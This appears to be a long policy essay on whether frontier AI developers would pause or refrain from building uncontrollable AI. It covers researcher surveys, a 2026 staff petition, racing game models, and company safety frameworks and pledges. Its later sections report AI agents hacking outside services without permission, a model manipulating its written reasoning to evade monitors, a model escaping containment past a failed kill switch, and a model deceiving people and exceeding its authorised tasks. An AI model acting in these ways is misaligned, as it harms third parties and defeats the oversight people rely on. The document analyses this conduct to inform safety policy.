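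Some of the older scepticism about loss of control rested on the belief that AGI was far away, which researchers have less reason to hold now than in 2024. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by November 2026 it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were sure AI would not manage soon.

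Researchers at the frontier companies seem to have started worrying about AI that improves itself earlier than academics did. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common a view is. Still, the company researchers were closer to the work, and a year later Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen.

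In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest result, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% preferred slower progress, but the two surveys used different questions and respondents, which may explain some of the difference. "Slowing or stopping" also covers everything from Anthropic's 14-day wait to a permanent ban. The July attack may have changed minds, but the November publication date does not prove that researchers answered after July.

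A survey released in September asked directly about losing control of AI, but its respondents were current and former American officials rather than AI researchers. Dozens of them put the chance at 10% or more (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Officials may one day have to respond to such an event, but they have no special knowledge of how likely it is.

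### The question nobody seems to have put to developers

No known survey of AI developers includes a question on whether anyone should build an AI system that people cannot control. Field came close by asking when people should build AGI, with "never" as one of the answers. Respondents were divided within and between professions. Those who answered "never" mostly rejected the idea that an off-switch would always work, giving it an average rating of 1.8, compared with 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon. But AGI need not be uncontrollable, and probably few of the respondents had worked on frontier models. The AAAI survey may have come closer, with a question about halting AGI research until people can fully control such systems, but it was sent to members of a scientific society rather than to developers specifically.

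Other sources do not fill the gap. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes finding out whether researchers at frontier companies would pledge to pause under certain conditions, but it has no results yet. *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement from July 2026, now lists 1,171 employees, but as a petition it has no count of the colleagues who disagreed.

Researchers who see a serious risk from AI do not always want to slow down, so their views on what should be built can't be inferred from their risk estimates. In the 2023 survey, at least half of the respondents gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more, while about 65% wanted progress to continue at its current speed or faster. These shares add up to 115%, so at least about 15% of respondents must have held both views. Some of them may have thought that AI would save more lives than it endangered,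 or that a slowdown would only help less careful developers.

If a survey asked developers whether anyone should build an AI system that cannot be controlled, most would probably say no. People who see AI as a tool could agree without conceding anything, since they do not expect such a system to exist. A more useful survey would ask staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other AI companies whether their company should train a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, then repeat the question for 5% and 20%. The answers would show how much risk developers would accept, which their leaders' statements have not yet made clear.

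## How competition changes what developers will do

How much risk a developer will accept depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A company that would never be the first to build a dangerous system might still build one if it thought a rival was about to. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about this problem.

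### What the staff asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of capabilities growing faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Their only request was for Washington to back international work on tools for pacing this research, both technical ones and ones for governance. One such tool might be a reliable way for inspectors to measure how much computing power a company uses for training, so that rivals would not have to rely on the company's own account.

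The AI workers who signed did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They also did not specify when anyone should use the tools, and none of them promised to build or refuse to build anything.

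They wanted the government involved because, they wrote, "intense competitive pressure" discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios took this to mean that no single lab can risk easing off, which is a stronger claim, since people can resist pressure. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack without waiting for anyone else, so one company can stop briefly on its own. It is less clear that a company would stop for long enough to fall behind, or that its rivals would believe it had stopped. Experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

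Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was much too soft. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, preferred Soares's sentence but thought far fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. That seems likely, given what some signatories wrote about their reasons.

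### Who signed

A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half worked at Anthropic. The table also shows a slightly later count, reproduced by thezvi, with company sizes estimated from LinkedIn.

| Employer | First copy | Later count | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who had signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
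| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |
| Others | 18 | – | – | – |

The shares are rough. Another figure for OpenAI's staff is about 4,500, which would raise its share to nearly 8%. The Google signatories include people from outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount is far too small to cover all of Google. The later count dates from the evening the statement appeared, so it leaves out people who signed afterwards. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August.

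Many of the signatories were senior. Amodei signed with several of Anthropic's other co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's signatories included Jakub Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed. Willison also lists Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Thezvi noticed that xAI was missing, but a day later Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI among the signatories' employers.

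Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the senior signatories. But OpenAI endorsed the statement, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Altman told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording. Because Anthropic endorsed it too, the statement is weak evidence of what employees would demand if their managers disagreed. One of thezvi's readers commented that letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, whereas this one was meant to change government policy.

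### What the signatories disagree about

Seventy people on the first day's list added public comments, and their views differed widely. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

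Dylan Moore of OpenAI and Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, differed on China. Moore wanted the United States to keep its advantage and not slow down while competitors advanced. Thiessen wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety and that Americans should work with it.

Others worried about who would end up in charge. Luke Drago of the start-up Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, which David Sacks has accused Amodei of. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

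Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means moving more research towards safety, not doing less research. A company could do that without delaying any models. Carroll and Atwood can both support having the option to slow down, but they would probably disagree about whether to use it and what slowing down would involve.

### "Someone else will build it"

One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but believed it was "trying its best". They seem to differ less about the risk than about whether someone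 worried about it should take part.

The best argument for taking part goes something like this:

1. If we stop, other developers will carry on.
2. One of them will build superintelligence not much later than we would have.
3. We would build it more carefully than they would.
4. So if we stop, the world will get superintelligence at nearly the same time, from less careful people.

A developer can accept this argument without being greedy or optimistic about AI. The argument gets stronger as the danger from a careless developer increases, because taking that developer's place would prevent more harm. It also applies to individual researchers, who may be replaced by someone less worried if they quit.

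The second step is weaker than it looks, because rivals copy the leader and Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If the leader stopped, its rivals might progress noticeably more slowly. Almost every developer would accept the third step as true of itself.

Elon Musk has been unusually open about building AI that he fears. In October 2024, while raising billions of dollars for xAI, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He had explained in 2023 that he was building AI because AGI seemed to be coming anyway. He could "either be a spectator or a participant", he said, and a spectator cannot do much to influence the outcome. He also did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023). In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he would certainly slow down AI and robotics if he could,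 "but I can't".

Participants have more influence than spectators, but they can use it badly or make everyone else hurry. Musk's point about a unipolar world is better, since a competitor might stop one company from controlling the only superintelligence. But a competitor is also one more developer that could lose control, so his point is a reason to accept more of that risk in exchange for less risk of one company dominating.

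By July 2025 Musk had added a more personal reason, saying he would like to be alive to see advanced AI even if it turned out to be bad for humanity (Fortune, 2025). That explains why he might want to build it, but it doesn't give the other people who would share the risk a reason to accept it.

A year later, Musk told The Economist that he expected that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He proposed that the leading companies talk every few weeks about safety and review one another's models before release. Fortune reported that the government would step in only if a company ignored a problem. This is much less than a slowdown, but if rivals can cooperate well enough to inspect each other's best models, it is less obvious that nobody could slow the race.

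### The argument from China

A national law can bind every company in the country but not other states. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei expressed a similar fear in July, when he warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

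A government with the only superintelligence is a serious worry because it might be able to watch all its citizens, put down any resistance and defeat any foreign army, and so might never fall. Most people would then have lost control of their future just as surely as if AI had escaped. The United States would therefore have to fear losing control to such a government as well as to AI, and racing would at least give it a chance of avoiding both.

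There is also some evidence that China would continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that shortly after the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. In autumn 2026, two Chinese ministries rejected the American calls to slow down. Bessent is probably right that China would not follow if the United States simply stopped.

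That is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement, which is what most supporters of pacing want. Some experts told Nolan that an agreement should be modeled on nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. OpenAI's Dean Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, since other countries would follow.

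The argument about China also assumes that whoever wins the race will control the result. If nobody can control superintelligence, the United States gains nothing by building it before China does. American developers with a nine-month lead could also spend six months on safety and still finish first, though they would have to be fairly sure how long their lead was.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July statement, thinks American companies can feasibly coordinate and is more worried about the rivalry with China. He compared that rivalry to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway. Those scientists had calculated before the test that this was practically impossible, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

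### A game for two companies

A simple game with illustrative numbers helps show when a company would hold back. Two companies each decide once whether to build a very powerful system, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one builds, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 3, because they have to share the market and spend heavily to compete. If either builds, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe in which each company loses 100, even if it held back.

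| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 6 | 1 − 100p |
| **Company builds** | 8 − 100p | 3 − 100p |

Leaving the catastrophe aside, building is worth 2 more than holding back, whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a company that builds creates the danger, which lowers its expected payoff by 100p. Building is then better only if 8 − 100p is greater than 6, which requires p to be below 2%. If the rival builds, the danger exists either way, so building is better at any value of p, because 3 − 100p is greater than 1 − 100p.

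So below 2%, a company builds whatever its rival does. Above 2%, it holds back only if its rival does.

At 1%, both companies build and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that commentators often mention. At 5%, however, a company that broke a mutual pause would get 3 instead of 6, so neither wants to break it. But if each expects the other to build, both will build and get −2. They could do better without changing what they want if each came to expect the other to pause.

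Suppose the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability r. Building gains the company 2 for certain, but adds to the danger only if the rival would have held back, so the expected loss is 100 × p × r. The company should therefore hold back if p × r is more than 2%. If the risk p is 5%, that means holding back if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. With Musk's estimate of 10% to 20%, the threshold is 20% at the low end of his range and 10% at the high end.

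Musk has several rivals, and the danger remains if even one of them builds a system it cannot control. If there are four rivals and each is 60% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 13%. A developer could therefore believe that each rival will probably hold back and still not expect all of them to do so.

The game also shows why a leader might ask for a law. If the government imposed a fine worth 3 on any company that built, building alone would bring in 5 before counting the danger, less than the 6 from holding back. Building alongside a rival would bring in nothing, less than the 1 from holding back. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did and however small the risk, as long as the government could catch everyone who built.

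The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%. The assumption that a second builder adds no danger matters more, because it is why a company joins in even when it thinks the system is very likely to cause a disaster.

### When a second builder adds danger

That assumption is doubtful, because two companies can make twice as many mistakes as one, and each may test less when the other is close behind. If the second company to build adds an extra risk, q, then a company whose rival is building gets 1 − 100p if it holds back and 3 − 100(p + q) if it builds too. It therefore builds only if q is below 2%.

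The size of p does not affect this decision. A company might think that its rival's system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and still join, as long as adding its own system would keep the total risk below 52%. If p and q are both above 2%, the company should hold back whatever its rival does, so trust no longer matters.

"Someone else will build it" is therefore an incomplete excuse, because it leaves out q. But a careful company may think its q is negative. In the earlier example, a careful developer has a 1% chance of losing control, a careless one has a 20% chance, and only the first system matters. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and each is equally likely to be first, the risk falls to 10.5%, so its q is −9.5%. By joining, it makes everyone safer and earns an extra 2.

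The careless developer may think it is the careful one. It will then calculate the same −9.5% and join in the belief that it is reducing the risk, though its real q is +9.5%. As long as only the first system matters and racing does not change how carefully anyone works, the two companies cannot both be right, because the combined risk is an average of their separate risks and so cannot be lower than both. They could both be right if competition made each of them more careful, which is what Amodei hopes a race to the top will do. If competition made them less careful, both could be wrong.

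A developer's estimate of its own q is therefore the number that most needs an outside check. An outsider would want to know how the developer's safety record compares with its rivals' and how much sooner everyone will reach dangerous capabilities because it took part, and the developer is badly placed to judge either.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

In the game, companies choose whether to build. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model in 2016, *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams are already building and choose only how careful to be. It works like this:

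1. Each team has some level of capability.
2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down.
4. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first powerful AI.
5. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

For example, one team has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the rival can win by choosing a safety level below 0.3. Whether the rival wants to do this depends on how much it hates losing. If it considers losing as bad as a disaster, it will take any chance of winning safely. The highest safety level the leader can then choose without being overtaken equals its lead, 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

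If the rival is less hostile and thinks a safe win by the leader is half as good as its own, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To win, the rival would have to choose a level below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth less to it than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it expects from losing. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, even though no one has become better at alignment.

More teams generally make the race more dangerous. This counts against Musk's reason for starting another company, at least if the concern is loss of control. The model does not cover the danger of one company dominating the world.

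Information about rivals' progress can also make development less safe. If the leader knows that its rival is only 0.05 behind, and the rival knows it too, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.05. Teams that do not know where they stand cannot match each other so closely, and on average they take more precautions. This raises a concern about Musk's proposal that rivals review one another's models before release, because the reviews would show everyone who was ahead. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements. If they could, they would need information to check that the others were keeping their promises, and sharing it would probably do more good than harm.

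The results depend on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI decides the outcome of the race and that a disaster is never worse for a developer than losing to its most hated rival. Most people would reject the second assumption because they would consider human extinction much worse than losing.

### When a state would choose to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) drops the second of these assumptions and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition.

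In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner gets all the benefit. The model also includes the size of the leader's lead and σ, a measure of how uncertain the technology is. A higher σ makes luck more important and a lead less decisive.

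The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states.

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. This situation, called Trust in the paper, is the same problem the two companies had when the risk was above 2%. The situation below the lower threshold is called Preemption, and the one above the upper threshold is called Safe Harmony.

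When one state is far ahead, there is a fourth possibility, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, and W is 1 and σ is 0.1, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway, and the other state races because the leader's caution gives it a chance. This is roughly what Bessent fears, and in that range he would be right that the other state would race, but the leader would still do better to pause.

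The thresholds depend a lot on the 15% risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues took that figure from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers are closer to guesses than measurements. If racing carried a 5% risk, evenly matched states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a mutual pause could hold.

A larger problem is how the paper defines a pause. In its formulas, if two states both pause, one of them still wins the race and gets superintelligence safely, only later. That is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a prohibition that might last for decades. If a pause meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, a state that broke it alone would have an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing C. Cheating would then have a positive expected value as long as C was below about 5.7. The result therefore depends on the assumption that pausing reliably makes superintelligence safe,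 which nobody has shown.

The paper lists other simplifications: there are only two states, they decide only once, and each acts as a single person would, although an American president has to think about the next election. According to the paper, adding more states would probably leave less room for a moratorium.

They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would make a pause easier to reach. Their evidence includes opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but there are more recent signs of support for regulation. For example, a Democratic congressman backed the staff statement and asked for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible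 AI Innovation*).

Bessent's view fits the model fairly well. If nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead, then W is 1 and a catastrophe is hardly worse than defeat, so C is close to 0. With evenly matched states and little uncertainty, C is below the threshold of 1.6, and both states race.

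## Whether written rules and conduct match the statements

No American law yet requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model, so whether a company would hold back depends on its own policies, the pledges it has signed and how it behaves when its models go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework is usually better evidence than a speech, because the company has to write down in advance what would make it stop.

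### What the companies' policies require

The table compares the five policies and gives the date of each version, because companies revise them often. Google, Meta and xAI may have changed some terms since then.

| Developer and version | Does it cover loss of control? | Does development ever stop, and not only release? | Can a rival's conduct relax the safeguards? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
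| OpenAI, April 2025 | Partly, mainly through AI self-improvement | Yes: "halt further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Yes, if a rival releases a similar model without them | OpenAI's leaders, with an advisory group below them and a board committee above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | Only a delay, if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
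| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, including models that resist shutdown | No automatic stop | Yes; what Google adopts may depend on whether others adopt something similar | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Meta, February 2025, replaced in 2026 | Not in 2025; added in 2026 | In 2025, "stop development" at the critical level; unclear since | In effect, yes (2025 version) | Senior managers |
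| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, measured mainly by how often a model lies | None found | None found | Employees responsible for each risk |

All five companies' written rules now cover loss of control in some form, but those rules can be very weak. xAI's 2025 policy accepted a model if it lied less than half the time on an honesty test. Passing that test would have shown almost nothing about whether anyone could switch the model off.

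Meta's 2025 rule is less strict than it looks, because a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent. If a rival had already released a model that could help build the same weapon, Meta's model would not have met that definition, and Meta could have continued developing it.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rule for stopping. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and even during development if the model reaches the Critical level.

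OpenAI promises to halt at the Critical level only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company resume once it had written the standard down. The introduction is stricter and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI's rules cover loss of control mainly under self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level there if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that, for several months, advances like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, take a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, for example). If "several months" means four, OpenAI would already have made about four such advances before the speed test applied.

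The abilities most closely tied to losing control have no Critical level. OpenAI puts a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown or undermine safeguards in its Research Categories, which lead to more study or stronger safeguards but not to a halt. If a model could survive and spread without human help, the listed response is to make that ability a tracked category. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 about its legal duties, gives loss of control its own risk tiers.

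OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses the models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

In April 2025 OpenAI weakened its promise to release only models with a risk of "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the revision, OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, remarked that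 "reality does not grade on a curve" and criticised the revision for downgrading or dropping several areas of risk.

Like DeepSeek's tiers, which also depend on other companies' models, the exception makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control.

In 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 28 September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the nuclear and aviation industries use. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue training,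 much as supporters of a ban want, though the company would still be assessing its own work. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to make the practices official.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic started with the strongest promise and then withdrew most of it. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger level without any. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if others did not. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told TIME that stopping while others continued would not have helped anyone.

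This reasoning, that of a careful developer who fears a careless rival, is now company policy. If two companies are a month apart, neither has much of a lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require either to stop, even if both thought their next model was dangerous. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei said in November that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He did not mention rivals, so in that respect his statement is stronger than the policy. If Anthropic were in second place and concluded that nobody could make the technology safe, his statement would require it to stop, but the written policy apparently would not. A policy binds staff more clearly than a remark in brackets in the chief executive's essay. If Anthropic means the stricter version, it could put it in the policy. Amodei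 hopes to formalise some of the company's recent voluntary steps, which would be a chance to do so.

### The joint pledges

Companies have also made joint pledges, which could in principle ease the fear that rivals will not hold back. The table sets out the three main ones.

| Pledge | Who signed | What they promised | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu | To set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them | No penalty |
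| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee | No stated penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No penalty reported |

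The oldest of the three comes closest to the principle that nobody should build an uncontrollable system. At the Seoul summit, the companies promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", with no exception for a company whose rivals continue developing or deploying theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all accepted this version of the principle two years before Altman and Brockman asked every frontier lab to commit to it. OpenAI (2025) said before the next summit that it remained committed to its pledges.

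The Seoul clause is weak because each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose a company sets its limit at a 1% chance of catastrophe, then finds that its next model carries a 3% chance and that nothing will lower it. It has promised not to build the model, but it could raise the limit to 5%, perhaps because a rival is building something worse, and proceed without breaking its promise. Outsiders could see the change if the company published both figures, but the frameworks mostly describe thresholds as capabilities and do not give a probability of catastrophe.

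The accord that President Trump and the companies signed at the White House is much weaker on this point. Its reported terms describe how companies should supervise their models but do not identify any model they should not build. Under these terms, each company has its own controls covering what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

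The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind, including four in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Another incident would presumably break the accord, but there would be no penalty. Trump called the document "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

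TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the evaluators' findings. A company could receive a damning report and show it only to its board.

The accord's best feature is its list of signatories, which includes Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, although none of the three has matched OpenAI's commitment. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, the measures might become law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as a success for self-regulation.

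The Paris Call, promoted by French president Emmanuel Macron, is even looser. The Next Web reported in November that the call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Its phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is not appropriate for the model that most needs it. Shared alerts are more useful, since Anthropic might have tightened its own test environments sooner if it had heard promptly about a break-out at OpenAI.

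Since 2024, the joint pledges have become more detailed about supervision and have dropped any mention of not building a system. This is a little surprising, because the companies' leaders were talking about that possibility far more in 2026 than in 2024.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached the Critical level

Most promises to stop are hard to test because their conditions have not been met. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is an exception.

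In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Events then moved quickly:

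- **7 August.** OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level.
- **18 August.** It announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
- **1 September.** It confirmed in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first it had placed at that level, and set out the safeguards it required.
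- **8 September.** By this date it had released the model, which Fortune (2026) described as new.

The whole process took about a month. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. It did not halt all development of Astra after 7 August, but continued some training and evaluation under its strictest security rules. The framework can be read as permitting this, because OpenAI had found only that Astra *might* be Critical, and by the time it confirmed this it had also specified the safeguards. But a company that decides both when a model has reached the limit and when the safeguards are adequate can make both decisions on the same day, in which case it may never have to halt development.

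OpenAI did more than the minimum in other ways. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes cutting test environments off from the internet, moving research to more secure systems one task at a time, and expanding monitoring. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This is better than most of the conditional commitments in the frameworks, because it has a clear trigger and a deadline, and it favours stopping when there is doubt.

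How well it works depends on the monitoring. Part of the system examines models' written reasoning, and by early September Jakub Pachocki was warning that this method was becoming less effective. Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, according to Fortune. OpenAI also inspects models' internal activity and actions, so it does not rely on this method alone.

OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Altman still expected to ship new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

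Outsiders could not check much of this, because the dates, the workloads on hold and the monitoring costs all come from OpenAI, which let outside assessors in only later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to work inside the company, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and publication. These groups may be able to verify the next pause.

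In August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. About two weeks later it paused some of its own training, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It was probably both following OpenAI and responding to its own incidents. Whatever its reasons, when one company pauses, its rivals do not necessarily continue at full speed.

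According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company acted on the danger only after it had become public.

### The model OpenAI did not release

By the end of September, TechSpot had reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its most powerful models, after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

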